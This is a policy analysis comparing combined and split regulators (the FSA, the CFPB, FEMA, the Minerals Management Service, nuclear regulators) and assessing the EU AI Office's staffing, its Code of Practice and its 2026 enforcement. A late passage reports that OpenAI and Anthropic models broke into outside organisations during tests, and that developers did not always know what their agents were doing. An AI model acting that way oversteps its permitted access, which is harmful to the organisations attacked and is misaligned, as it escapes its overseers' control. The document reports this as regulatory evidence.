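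From 2004 to 2008, one of the FSA's main priorities was an initiative called Treating Customers Fairly. Banks had to document how they looked after customers, and supervisors had to read the documents and visit the banks. The FSA later concluded that this work had taken up a lot of its RBS supervision team's time while the risks to the bank's soundness were growing fast.

The FSA's board also paid little attention to the soundness of banks. The table covers its meetings from January 2006 to July 2007, just before the financial crisis began.

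| What came before the board | Items | Items on bank soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Major topics for discussion | 61 | 1 |
| Chief executive's reports | 110 | 1 |
| Reports from the director in charge of the big banks | 229 | 5 |

Two of the last five items concerned ABN AMRO, a Dutch bank that both RBS and Barclays wanted to buy. They covered how the FSA and its Dutch counterpart would divide their responsibilities, but not the danger to the buyer. RBS led the group that bought ABN AMRO, and the purchase played a significant role in RBS's collapse. The minutes may leave out some remarks, and board members later recalled informal discussions of banking risks, which they had thought manageable.

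The FSA team supervising RBS shrank from 7.5 people in October 2006 to 4.5 a year later, when the bank had more than 200,000 employees. For part of 2007, one supervisor covered investment banking at both RBS and Barclays. The team's level of activity gave little sign of a problem, since the FSA held 511 meetings with RBS between January 2005 and the bank's collapse, more than the average for its competitors.

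Much of the neglect these figures show had causes other than crowding out. Managers had cut the team under a policy of "fewer, better staff", and then moved some of the remaining supervisors to the wider market crisis, which itself threatened banks' soundness. The FSA's risk specialists spent much of 2006 and 2007 checking banks' models for Basel II, a new set of international capital rules. This work was about soundness, not consumer complaints, but the specialists still missed the danger, and the rules failed to reveal that banks had too little capital.

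Politicians also wanted gentle supervision. In 2005 Gordon Brown, then Chancellor, promised "not just a light touch but a limited touch". That June the FSA's chairman assured Prime Minister Tony Blair that the FSA assigned only a fraction as many staff to a bank as US regulators assigned to one of similar size. Regulators in many countries believed that financial markets had become more stable. The Netherlands had already assigned bank soundness and conduct to separate regulators, but its government still had to nationalise the Dutch part of ABN AMRO in October 2008.

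The FSA also had a reason to prioritize customers. Banks and insurers had sold millions of people unsuitable pensions and mortgage products, and the FSA was still dealing with the consequences while the next scandal developed.

The FSA had an interest in how the collapse was explained, since an explanation that blamed politicians and beliefs held worldwide spread the responsibility. But it also published embarrassing figures about its own board, and two outside advisers examined the work. By then the government had decided to break up the FSA, so its leaders had little reason to defend the combined structure.

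### Two regulators instead of one

In 2009 the FSA's board agreed that, if the agency was not split, it should have one sub-board for soundness and another for conduct. This less drastic remedy would have made senior people responsible for each mission within a single agency. The government elected in 2010 split the agency instead, so nobody found out whether sub-boards would have worked.

In April 2013 the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, took over supervising the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority took over supervising how firms treat customers. This split is known as "twin peaks". Adair Turner, the last chairman of the Financial Services Authority, expected it to keep supervisors' attention on soundness even when most people thought the risks were low.

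His prediction is hard to test, because almost any regulator concentrates on soundness after a banking crisis. The FSA had increased its RBS team to 23 people by June 2011, while it was still a combined body. International capital rules also became much stricter. Under the new rules, a bank like RBS would need capital worth at least 9.5% of its risk-weighted assets or face limits on paying dividends. The FSA estimated that RBS had about 2% at the end of 2007, and that the new rules would have prevented it from bidding for ABN AMRO. If British banks stay sound for decades, the capital rules may be a bigger reason than the split.

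Specialisation has not prevented serious failures in conduct regulation. The investment firm London Capital & Finance collapsed in 2019 after selling risky bonds to thousands of savers. Dame Elizabeth Gloster's independent investigation found in 2020 that the Financial Conduct Authority had not supervised the firm effectively. Although the authority was not responsible for overseeing big banks' capital, it still had tens of thousands of other firms to supervise.

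Australia adopted twin peaks in 1998. Twenty years later a royal commission under Kenneth Hayne found widespread misconduct by banks and criticised the conduct regulator for preferring negotiation to court action. Hayne still recommended keeping the two regulators separate. He evidently thought the conduct regulator needed to become tougher, and that a merger would not achieve this.

### The opposite complaint in the United States

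Before 2010, the Federal Reserve and several other American agencies checked banks for both financial soundness and compliance with consumer law. Critics said the agencies put soundness first. A bank that charges its customers hidden fees earns more money, so a supervisor who worries mainly about the bank's capital may be reluctant to stop it. The two missions can therefore conflict, as well as compete for staff.

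The critics' best example is mortgage lending. In 1994 Congress gave the Federal Reserve the power to ban unfair mortgage lending, but the Federal Reserve did not use it to write broad rules until 2008, after the housing market crashed. By then, lenders were also failing because many borrowers could not repay their loans. A supervisor who had taken the borrowers' complaints seriously might have noticed the threat to the banks earlier. Supporters of a combined AI agency can also cite this example, because it suggests that everyday complaints may provide early warning of a catastrophe.

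In *Structured to Fail?*, a dissertation on US regulators that later became a book, Carrigan (2012) describes the remedy, in which the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 moved consumer protection from the Federal Reserve and other bank supervisors to a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Despite its reputation as a separate agency, the bureau began as something close to a protected unit within the Federal Reserve. It formally belongs to the Federal Reserve but has its own head, whom the US President appoints. Its money comes from the Federal Reserve's earnings, so it does not depend on a yearly vote in Congress.

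Congress also used a milder remedy, for bank supervision. It left the Federal Reserve in charge of supervising large banks but created a vice chairman for supervision, so that a senior official would be responsible for it. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, had argued that supervising banks gave the Fed knowledge it needed as a lender of last resort.

The bureau's independence from bank supervisors did not protect it from politicians. In February 2025 its acting director ordered staff to stop most of their work, and that summer Congress cut the maximum it could draw from the Federal Reserve by almost half. Bank supervisors could no longer neglect consumers in favour of banks' soundness, but opponents of consumer regulation now had only one agency to weaken, rather than the several they would have faced before 2010.

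In Britain, everyday work took priority over guarding against rare disasters. Critics said the reverse happened in the US, although the missions were much the same. *Financial Regulatory Agency Behavior*, an article on why financial regulators' priorities swing back and forth, argues that legislators leave the order of a regulator's goals unclear, so the regulator's choice depends on its past practice, political control and the state of the economy. That fits the FSA, which had dealt with many mis-selling scandals and worked under politicians who saw little danger in a booming economy.

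### FEMA inside the Department of Homeland Security

President Jimmy Carter created the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in 1979 by merging several disaster organisations. According to an account published by the Hoover Institution, the merger improved disaster response because states and other agencies now had a single office to call. FEMA mostly dealt with natural disasters such as floods and storms. In 2003 it joined the new Department of Homeland Security, whose overriding purpose was to prevent another attack like that of 11 September 2001.

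The Department of Homeland Security combined 22 agencies with nearly a quarter of a million employees. Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast examine its creation in *Crisis Bureaucracy*. President George W. Bush had promised that the reorganisation would not cost more. The agencies therefore received new security duties without a promise of larger budgets, and had to take staff and money from their older work. Many of those involved understood this at the time. Cohen and colleagues argue that weakening some of the older missions suited the White House, but leave open how far it planned this.

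The Coast Guard shows how hard it is to protect an agency's existing missions when it takes on new ones. A bipartisan group of legislators tried to keep it out of the Department of Homeland Security because they feared for its work on pollution and safety at sea. They failed, but the law that created the department barred any significant reduction in the Coast Guard's other missions. Cuéllar's *Hidden Environmental and Regulatory Implications of Homeland Security* nevertheless describes pressure on the Coast Guard's regulatory work from new security missions and budget shifts.

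GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005), an audit by the US Congress's spending watchdog, examined the Department of Homeland Security's preparedness grants to first responders, such as police officers, firefighters and ambulance crews. It came out a few weeks before Hurricane Katrina. In the 2005 budget year, three programmes for terrorism received about $2.4 billion, almost three of every four grant dollars. Programmes for all kinds of emergency received about $960 million.

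Many first responders disagreed with these priorities. Of 39 fire, police and other departments that answered a question about the federal programmes, 31 said the programmes did not focus on all hazards. They expected floods, hurricanes and fires far more often than a chemical weapons attack. One official worried about specialised equipment "rotting on the shelf".

But money for terrorism often helped with other disasters. The Department of Homeland Security had listed 36 capabilities that the country needed, and GAO found that 30 applied to every kind of emergency. A team that can search a collapsed building, for example, can do so after a bombing or an earthquake. The other six were specific to terrorism, and five of those concerned preventing attacks. AI agencies might find a similar pattern, in which much of their incident response is useful for both missions but more of their prevention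 work is specific to one.

The grants are weaker evidence about the effect of the merger. Spending on terrorism had begun to rise before the department existed, and Congress had written the priority into law. Congress could have voted the same sums for terrorism even if FEMA had remained independent. Spending on all-hazards programmes also grew between 2001 and 2005, but more slowly. The clearest example of a cut is the government's proposal for 2006, which would have reduced grants to fire departments from $715 million to $500 million.

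Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005 and killed more than 1,000 people, many of them in New Orleans after its flood defences failed. Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) predicted the next month that people would debate for years how far the department's policies had helped or hindered the response. Other failures clearly mattered, including that of the flood defences, which FEMA had not built. FEMA's head, Michael Brown, also lacked relevant experience, but a president can appoint an unqualified head to an independent agency too.

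After an inquiry, a Senate committee recommended keeping disaster response inside the Department of Homeland Security but giving it to a stronger agency. Congress did something similar in the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006, which kept FEMA in the department as a distinct body. The Act barred the department's secretary from substantially reducing FEMA's functions, or permanently diverting its staff and equipment to other work, without Congress's approval. It also required FEMA's administrator to have experience in emergency management. These provisions gave FEMA much firmer legal safeguards than most protected units have.

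Two articles from September 2025 suggest that this protection has limits. The American Prospect (2025), a left-leaning magazine, complained that FEMA again had an unqualified leader and that its disaster response again relied on improvisation, despite the reforms. Good Authority's *Hurricanes can bring disaster. Presidents can help* (2025) argued that the White House had weakened FEMA's ability to respond. Both are critics' judgements made before that year's hurricane season had ended. But a law that stops a secretary from moving staff to counterterrorism does little against a president who wants FEMA to do less, because he can leave posts vacant or put an acting official in charge without transferring any staff.

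### A comparison across many agencies

Inquiries into single disasters can't show whether combined agencies usually do worse. Christopher Carrigan tried to find out by comparing a broad set of US federal agencies. He used the White House budget office's grades for federal programmes to look at how well each agency met its goals. Regulators that also had another kind of job, such as collecting revenue, performed worse on average than agencies that did not. Carrigan also used surveys of federal employees to examine whether unclear goals might be part of the reason.

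*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, his later article from 2018, reports that agencies with more programmes perform worse, largely because they are more likely to have to treat the same people or companies in conflicting ways. For example, an agency may have to help a company grow under one programme and punish it under another.

Carrigan compares agencies that only regulate with agencies that also do other work. An agency that policed both biased hiring tools and dangerous frontier models, and did nothing else, would only regulate, so the findings are weaker evidence against a combined AI agency than they first appear. Such an agency would take conflicting attitudes towards a developer only in some cases, such as disputes over storing users' data. The number of programmes might still matter, since a larger agency has more to coordinate.

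A lower average doesn't show that splitting an agency would improve it, either. Politicians may combine jobs because one depends on the other, and such jobs may be harder to do well under any arrangement. Carrigan finds that the need to coordinate can justify a combined agency. He also examines keeping two groups of staff apart within one agency, which makes each group's purpose clearer but means they learn less from each other. Protected units for AI would have the same drawback if bias testers and weapons testers stopped sharing their findings about the same model.

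*Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2017), which grew out of the dissertation, challenges the habit of blaming disasters on agency structure. One of its main cases is the Minerals Management Service, which the US Interior Department created in 1982. The service oversaw the safety of offshore drilling, encouraged oil and gas development, and collected the government's share of the proceeds. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig led to a spill of several million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Many critics blamed the service's combination of jobs. About a month after the explosion, the Interior Department announced that it would split the service into three.

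Carrigan doubts that the combination explains so much. The staff who collected revenue worked largely in Colorado, far from the Gulf, so the service had already separated them from much of the drilling work. He also argues that political and public preferences helped set the service's priorities. If voters and Congress want more oil, they will pressure a separate safety regulator too.

### Why nuclear power and offshore oil are weaker parallels

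People debating AI often mention the Minerals Management Service together with the US Atomic Energy Commission. From 1954, the commission had to both promote civilian nuclear power and license reactors. Critics accused it of letting promotion weaken safety, and Congress abolished it in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, and another agency took over research and development. Japan's nuclear safety agency faced similar criticism after the Fukushima meltdown in 2011. The Cato Institute's review of Carrigan's book describes that agency as responsible for both promoting and overseeing nuclear power.

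The Minerals Management Service and the Atomic Energy Commission each oversaw safety in an industry and had an interest in its growth. Keeping a well closed could cost the Service revenue, and refusing a licence could set back the Commission's plans for nuclear power. A combined AI agency would have no such reason to be lenient with developers if its only missions were present-day harms and catastrophic risks. It might have too few testers for both, but finding bias in a model would not in itself undermine its work on biological weapons risks.

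The nuclear and oil cases are therefore better evidence against asking an AI regulator to promote the industry than against giving it two protective missions. An agency that worked only on frontier models would face the same conflict if it also had to help developers grow.

The nuclear case suggests that reorganising an agency may not quickly change its priorities. In March 1979, four years after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The commission that President Carter appointed to investigate found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulator. Many of the regulator's staff had come from the Atomic Energy Commission. A government that splits an AI agency will probably have to staff the new bodies with people from the old one, who may keep its priorities for years.

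### How far the cases can settle the question

In each case below, the government changed something else at about the same time as it changed the structure, so a later improvement could have come from either change.

| Agency | Mission that critics thought neglected | New structure | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Services Authority | Bank soundness | Two regulators | Stricter capital rules, larger supervision teams |
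| US bank supervisors | Consumer protection | A bureau with its own head and funding | New limits on mortgage lending |
| FEMA | Natural disasters | A protected unit | A former fire chief as its head |
| Minerals Management Service | Drilling safety | Three bodies | New safety rules for offshore wells |

The first and third cases support the idea that an agency focuses on whichever mission the last crisis involved. The FSA concentrated on customers after mis-selling scandals, and Homeland Security concentrated on terrorism after the attacks of 2001. An AI agency could shift its attention between its missions in the same way.

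None of the cases shows that separation would have prevented the disaster. The FSA could have assigned more people to RBS without changing its structure, and later it did. The US could have used its mortgage powers better before 2008 without creating a new bureau. But these agencies corrected their priorities only after the damage. That is the best argument for an arrangement that makes neglect harder in calm years, such as a second agency, a protected budget or a senior official responsible for one mission.

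The well-known cases are also a biased sample, because people investigate an agency's structure after it fails and seldom write long reports about a combined agency that does both jobs well. Suppose a country has 40 agencies with two missions and 10 with one, and a tenth of each group fails badly. Investigators will write about four agencies with two missions and one with a single mission. Anyone who reads only those reports may conclude that two missions cause failure, although both groups fail at the same rate.

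Governments also tend to respond to failure by switching to whichever structure they did not have. Britain split its combined financial regulator after a banking crisis. After the attacks of 2001, the US merged 22 agencies in response to complaints that too many shared responsibility for domestic security. Studying either case alone would show the dangers of the structure that was replaced, but not the dangers of the alternative.

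Carrigan's broader comparison avoids much of this problem because it includes agencies that did not cause a famous disaster. But performance grades are a poor guide to whether an agency is ready for a rare disaster. Britain's National Audit Office published a review of the FSA in April 2007, eighteen months before RBS collapsed, and a Treasury minister said it showed that the regulator was "a world leader in a number of areas".

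## The EU AI Office: one body with both missions

The EU's AI Office works on both present-day harms and catastrophic risks. It also has to promote AI, the kind of extra job that caused trouble for the American nuclear and offshore-oil regulators. The office gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, and no inquiry has yet examined its record. But its staff numbers, a dispute over the Code of Practice and its first four months of enforcement offer some early evidence on whether one mission crowds out the other.

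### Six units in one department

The office is part of the Commission's digital policy department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT). Its head, Lucilla Sioli, works under the department's director-general, and both answer to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, security and democracy. The AI Act gives the enforcement powers over general-purpose models to the Commission, not to any one team, so senior officials can move people between teams, and none of the office's six units is protected from this.

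The European Commission lists the six units along with two advisers, one on science and one on international affairs. A description from 2024, which EUbusiness reproduces, explains what three of the units do:

- Regulation and Compliance coordinates the way the Act applies across the EU, and contributes to investigations and penalties.
- AI Safety identifies the systemic risks of very capable models, and works out how to test for them and reduce them.
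- Excellence in AI and Robotics supports and funds research.

The other three are called AI Innovation and Policy Coordination, AI for Societal Good, and AI in Health and Life Science. As their names suggest, they work mainly on getting people to develop and use AI.

Catastrophic risk therefore has its own unit, but present-day harms do not. Cases about deception or banned products go to the compliance unit, which must also help punish developers of frontier models. If that unit became overloaded, nobody at the same level would have the job of speaking up for victims of present-day harms.

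The office does substantial work to promote AI. The Apply AI strategy of October 2025 aims to get more companies, especially small ones, to adopt the technology, and the GenAI4EU programme supports new uses in 14 industrial sectors and in public services. One unit could help a company while another investigates it. The lead scientific adviser's brief covers both model testing and "innovation and adoption", according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

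The conflict is probably milder than it was for the American oil regulator, which collected money from the wells it inspected. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so the EU has little reason to shield them for the sake of European industry. It would have more reason to go easy on Mistral, which is French.

### Staff numbers and the 38 extra posts

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Commission official counted 145 people in the office in late July 2026. The two units that do most of the enforcement had about half the staff, with 34 people in the compliance unit and 38 in the safety unit.

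The office had more than 100 staff a year after its launch in June 2024, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*, and more than 140 by June 2026. Virkkunen gave the second figure in an answer to a member of the European Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work*. Virkkunen put the safety unit at over 40 people, slightly more than the official counted in July, and said most had technical backgrounds. People may have left in between, or the two counts may have treated temporary staff differently.

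Press reports disagree about whether the office was growing again that summer. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press story of 31 July, reported that the EU was adding 38 people to the office. Fortune ran the same story, McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026), under a headline about "a new team of 38 bureaucrats". But a day earlier Soares had reported that the Commission had only proposed 38 extra posts, and that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

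Soares is more likely to be right, because her account explains what still had to happen before anyone could start work. The safety unit coincidentally already had 38 people, which may be partly why a proposal for 38 posts was described as a new team of 38. The European Parliament and the member states' governments had until the end of 2026 to adopt the budget, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission presents draft budget plan for 2027*. If they approve all the posts and all go to the two enforcement units, those units will grow from 72 people to 110.

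Even that would be fewer than several observers want. Christoph notes that the advocacy group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the compliance and safety units alone. AISI, which has no enforcement duties, employed about 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical staff.

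### A safety unit without a head

The safety unit had no permanent head from the middle of 2024 until the end of 2025, according to the Croatian news site tportal's summary of a Politico report. Sioli led it temporarily while also running the whole office. During those months outside experts wrote the Code of Practice, and developers' first duties under the Act took effect.

In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving EU official who had worked on telecoms policy, roaming charges and the distribution of technology funds. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety. This lack of experience may matter less than it seems if he knows how to get a decision through the Commission, since the unit had already hired specialists, including Simon Möller from Google. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024,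 but that post was also still vacant the following autumn. By August 2026 the Commission had given it to Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford.

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, gives several reasons for the delays. The office advertised salaries equivalent to $55,000 to $120,000, with low taxes, while technical staff at the leading developers can earn more than $1 million. Hiring took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The office can hire only EU citizens, and politicians like a balance of nationalities among its staff. AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles and pay more than usual civil-service rates. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025.

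Transformer attributes the long vacancy in the unit for catastrophic risk to the Commission's pay scales and hiring rules, which doesn't suggest that other work crowded out that mission. A separate EU agency for frontier models would have had the same trouble if it used the same pay scales and rules. Parliament and the member states could have exempted a new agency from them, but they could equally have exempted the AI Office.

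For about a year and a half, the head of the safety unit was also responsible for research funding, health projects and the adoption of AI by small firms. The head of a separate agency would not have had those distractions. It is hard to tell how much the safety work suffered, because the unit did see the Code through to publication.

### How the Code of Practice ranked the risks

The sharpest dispute about the office's priorities concerned discrimination. The AI Office organised the drafting of the Code of Practice, which thirteen independent experts wrote with comments from about 1,000 companies, academics, campaigners and officials. Developers who follow the Code can presume that they comply with the Act, so they can more safely ignore a risk that the Code leaves out.

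| Version | Risks that developers had to assess | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six, including large-scale discrimination | Additional risks to consider |
| Second draft, December 2024 | A main list, including nuclear risks and loss of human oversight | "Additional risks for consideration", including fundamental rights and infrastructure |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Four | An optional list, now including discrimination |
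| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | Developers must analyse whether other risks are systemic |

The second draft made the ranking explicit. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, an analysis for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, write that critics attacked the draft for creating a hierarchy absent from the Act. They describe large-scale discrimination as optional from that draft on. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, say that discrimination moved to the optional list only in the third draft. Their dating is probably more accurate, because two of them took part in the drafting as members of the working group.

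The third draft, which the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) presented on 11 March, left four risks for compulsory assessment:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents
- cyber offence, meaning the use of AI to attack computer systems
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation

The optional list was much longer and included discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, sexual images of children, non-consensual sexual images, environmental damage and threats to democratic processes. It covered most of what people in this dispute would call present-day harm, although several entries, such as a major accident or a threat to the financial system, could also be catastrophic.

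For each risk on the compulsory list, a developer had to define levels of danger and say which level would be unacceptable. Outside assessors would then check this work, but only for the risks the developer had selected. Suppose a model gave lower marks to job applicants who wrote in a regional dialect. If the developer had left discrimination off its list, it would not have had to say how much bias was too much, and the assessors would have had no duty to notice the omission.

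### What the drafters and their critics argued

The drafters' main reason was legal. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On a strict reading, bias does not qualify because weaker and older models are also biased, while the ability to help design a pathogen may. The drafters accepted that the optional risks were serious, but thought other parts of the Act, along with EU laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets, dealt with them better.

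The critics read the same definition differently. The definition also refers to a model's reach and its foreseeable effects on fundamental rights. A biased model that thousands of companies build into their products can do great harm because it affects so many people, even if it is no more biased than an older model. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues cited a letter in which the Act's lead negotiators said much the same. One of those colleagues, Laura Caroli, had worked on the Act for a member of the European Parliament.

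*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the European branch of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, also disputed the claim that bias is unrelated to capability. It cited research in which larger language models understood African American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers. If that pattern holds generally, bias can be specific to strong models, as the strict reading requires, but one line of research on one dialect cannot establish that the pattern is general.

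CDT then went through the other laws one by one:

- The AI Act's duties on products apply only if the product falls in a regulated category. A strong model may end up in many products that do not.
- Where a product is in such a category, its maker has to reduce only the risks that it can deal with by designing the product differently. It usually cannot change a model that it bought from someone else.
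- The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest technology companies, does not require any such assessment.

This is the strongest part of the criticism. Leaving discrimination out of the Code was defensible only if someone else would check the model for it, and CDT shows that often nobody would be required to. But a gap in other laws doesn't determine what "systemic risk" means in the AI Act. The drafters could not fix every such gap by broadening the definition, and one European trade body, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, thought that even the final text went beyond the Act.

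The drafters also had practical motives. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*, an open letter from campaigners and academics, quotes the Code's chairs explaining that they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many developers already used. Those frameworks concentrate on weapons, hacking and similar dangers, and several do not mention bias. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues add that a participant at a closed workshop defended lighter requirements as a way to stop Europe missing out on innovation. The participant is anonymous and the report comes from opponents of the draft, so it is weak evidence of what the drafters thought, but it fits the worry about an office that has to both regulate and promote AI.

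The letter's signatories came from different camps and included children's-rights groups, free-speech groups and Pour Demain, which wants far more people supervising the most capable models. Supporters of strict frontier rules evidently did not think bias testing would compete for the office's time, or at least not enough to keep them from signing.

### What the final text did

The final Code appeared on 10 July 2025. Torchio and Goodger welcome the removal of the two-tier ranking of risks. A developer must now systematically analyse whether risks beyond the four named ones, such as major accidents, sexual images of children or harm to users' mental health, are systemic for its model. The Code lists risks to fundamental rights as possible systemic risks.

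However, developers must still assess the four risks in every case, whereas they may stop examining a risk to fundamental rights once they conclude that it is not systemic. The Code still does not list discrimination by name, so Torchio and Goodger want the next revision, due by 2027, to add it.

Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act, said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But he and four other members also complained that the final text weakened risk assessment and that the Commission had allowed last-minute removals. They wrote that they had not seen the final draft in advance, while most developers reportedly had.

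### Crowding out, or a reading of the law?

Little in the Code's history suggests that work on catastrophic risk crowded out work on present-day harms. The outside experts who wrote the text argued that the definition excluded bias and that other laws covered it, not that the AI Office had too few people to check for it. An EU agency devoted entirely to catastrophic risk would have had at least as much reason to read the definition narrowly, and fewer staff who might object.

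The case is more useful as evidence of whether a legal definition can separate the two missions. The drafters tried to write one, and they argued for four months over which mission covered bias in a very widely used model. A government that created two agencies would have to settle the same argument in its statute, and developers would have a reason to reopen it whenever they disliked the agency inspecting them.

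The narrow reading may not last. In a press statement in late July 2026, just before its powers took effect, the Commission gave examples of the large-scale harms that developers of the most advanced models must address. They included the four risks from the Code and "threats to fundamental rights". The statement does not change the Code, and developers that have signed the Code can still cite its shorter compulsory list. But after this statement, the Commission would find it hard to argue in court that systemic risks exclude threats to fundamental rights.

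### The systems that the Digital Omnibus moved to Brussels

The AI Act distinguishes models from systems, which are the products people use, such as a chatbot or a tool for ranking applicants. The Act originally assigned supervision of most systems to national authorities. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved supervision of two groups of systems to the AI Office. The first is systems whose underlying general-purpose model comes from the same company or group of companies. The second is systems built into the very large platforms and search engines that fall under the Digital Services Act.

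| Product | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| A hiring tool that a start-up builds on another company's model | A national authority |
| A hiring tool that a model's developer builds on its own model | The AI Office, unless an exception applies |
| An image generator inside a very large online platform | The AI Office, unless an exception applies |
| An AI system that an EU institution uses | The European Data Protection Supervisor |

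The first two products could look identical to an applicant. They are treated differently because in the second case one company controls both the model and the product. Officials who already have the model's documents can trace a fault from the rejected applicant back to the training data without asking another authority for help. Supporters of a combined body make the same argument for it. This arrangement also puts the best-known chatbots under the office's supervision, since most of them, including ChatGPT, come from the company that trained the model.

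Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *Can EU plans to centralize AI law enforcement endure pushback* that Italy, Germany and other governments opposed the plan, arguing that it would undermine their own regulators. They asked for narrower powers, a clearer division of responsibilities and exemptions for sensitive areas. The Council, where the governments negotiate EU laws, then worked through a series of compromise texts. The second limited the office's powers, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*.

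The governments got part of what they wanted. The enacted law lists exceptions in which national authorities supervise systems that the AI Office would otherwise oversee, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. These exceptions protect national expertise but bring back the problem the transfer was supposed to solve. If an excepted system fails because of a fault in the model, the national authority will handle the complaint, but the AI Office will have the power to make the developer fix the model.

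The Omnibus makes the office much more of a combined body. Before, it dealt with individual victims only indirectly. Now it runs a complaint tool for anyone who believes a system under its supervision breaks the Act, and it enforces the ban on "nudification" apps alongside national authorities. Its everyday work is still light because the same law postponed the duties on high-risk systems. Once those duties apply, rejected job applicants and borrowers will be able to complain about products from the same companies whose frontier models the office is testing.

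That will be a better test of crowding out than anything so far. The 38 posts the Commission has proposed are for its "new enforcement tasks" in general. The 110 people would have to cover frontier models, copyright, transparency labels, banned products and, eventually, high-risk systems from some of the world's largest companies.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The office prefers to talk first. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a European Commission page of answers for companies, describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the Commission's first choice and formal powers as an option when dialogue is not sufficient. The Commission had been holding such talks with developers for a year before it could fine them.

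The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One set required developers of some of the most advanced models to explain how they secure those models, use outside evaluators and monitor what happens after release. The other went to more than 30 other companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the office's informal talks. They had to supply the summary and explain how they comply with copyright law.

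So most of the companies that received a request were asked about copyright. Using authors' work without permission is a present-day harm with identifiable victims. Judging by the number of requests, the office did not begin by concentrating on catastrophic risk. But that number shows little about how the staff spent their time, because checking whether a company has published a document is much quicker than checking whether it can keep control of its agents.

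The later requests were about agents. Over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations during tests. Virkkunen told an AI summit in Dublin in October that the office had asked for information on security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the office acted because it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Virkkunen also told European news agencies that several Chinese companies had received requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

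On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

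It is uncertain whether the office can do much about these attacks. Euronews reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to them. One difficulty is that the attacks began during tests, while the Act mostly covers models that a company puts on the European market. Torchio and Goodger had warned about this weakness in the Code a year earlier. A developer has to send the office its full report on a model only when it releases the model, and the Code has no measures for reducing the risks of models still in internal use.

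The office is also preparing to do more of its own testing. According to *EU-Kommission* (2026), the German trade publication etailment's summary of a report by the technology site heise, the Commission is building secure environments for examining the most advanced models. That would reduce its dependence on developers' accounts of their models.

By early December the Commission had announced no formal investigation, fine or order under the rules for general-purpose models. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that requests for information always come first and that investigations were possible. Four months is a short time for a case against a large company, so the absence of penalties is not yet a sign of weakness.

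The Commission has mostly used another law, the Digital Services Act, to address sexual images. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into X under that act after manipulated sexual images made with the company's Grok tool appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It also used the act to send questions to Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta on the day the ban on nudification apps took effect, The Brussels Times reported.

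Counting only the AI Office's own actions would understate what the Commission does about present-day harms, because the Commission's officials for online platforms work in the same department and can act against an app store while the AI Office questions a developer. Discrimination is the one area with no public enforcement so far, but the office can hardly be blamed for that, since the main duties that would cover it do not apply yet.

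### Which risks should a small office pursue?

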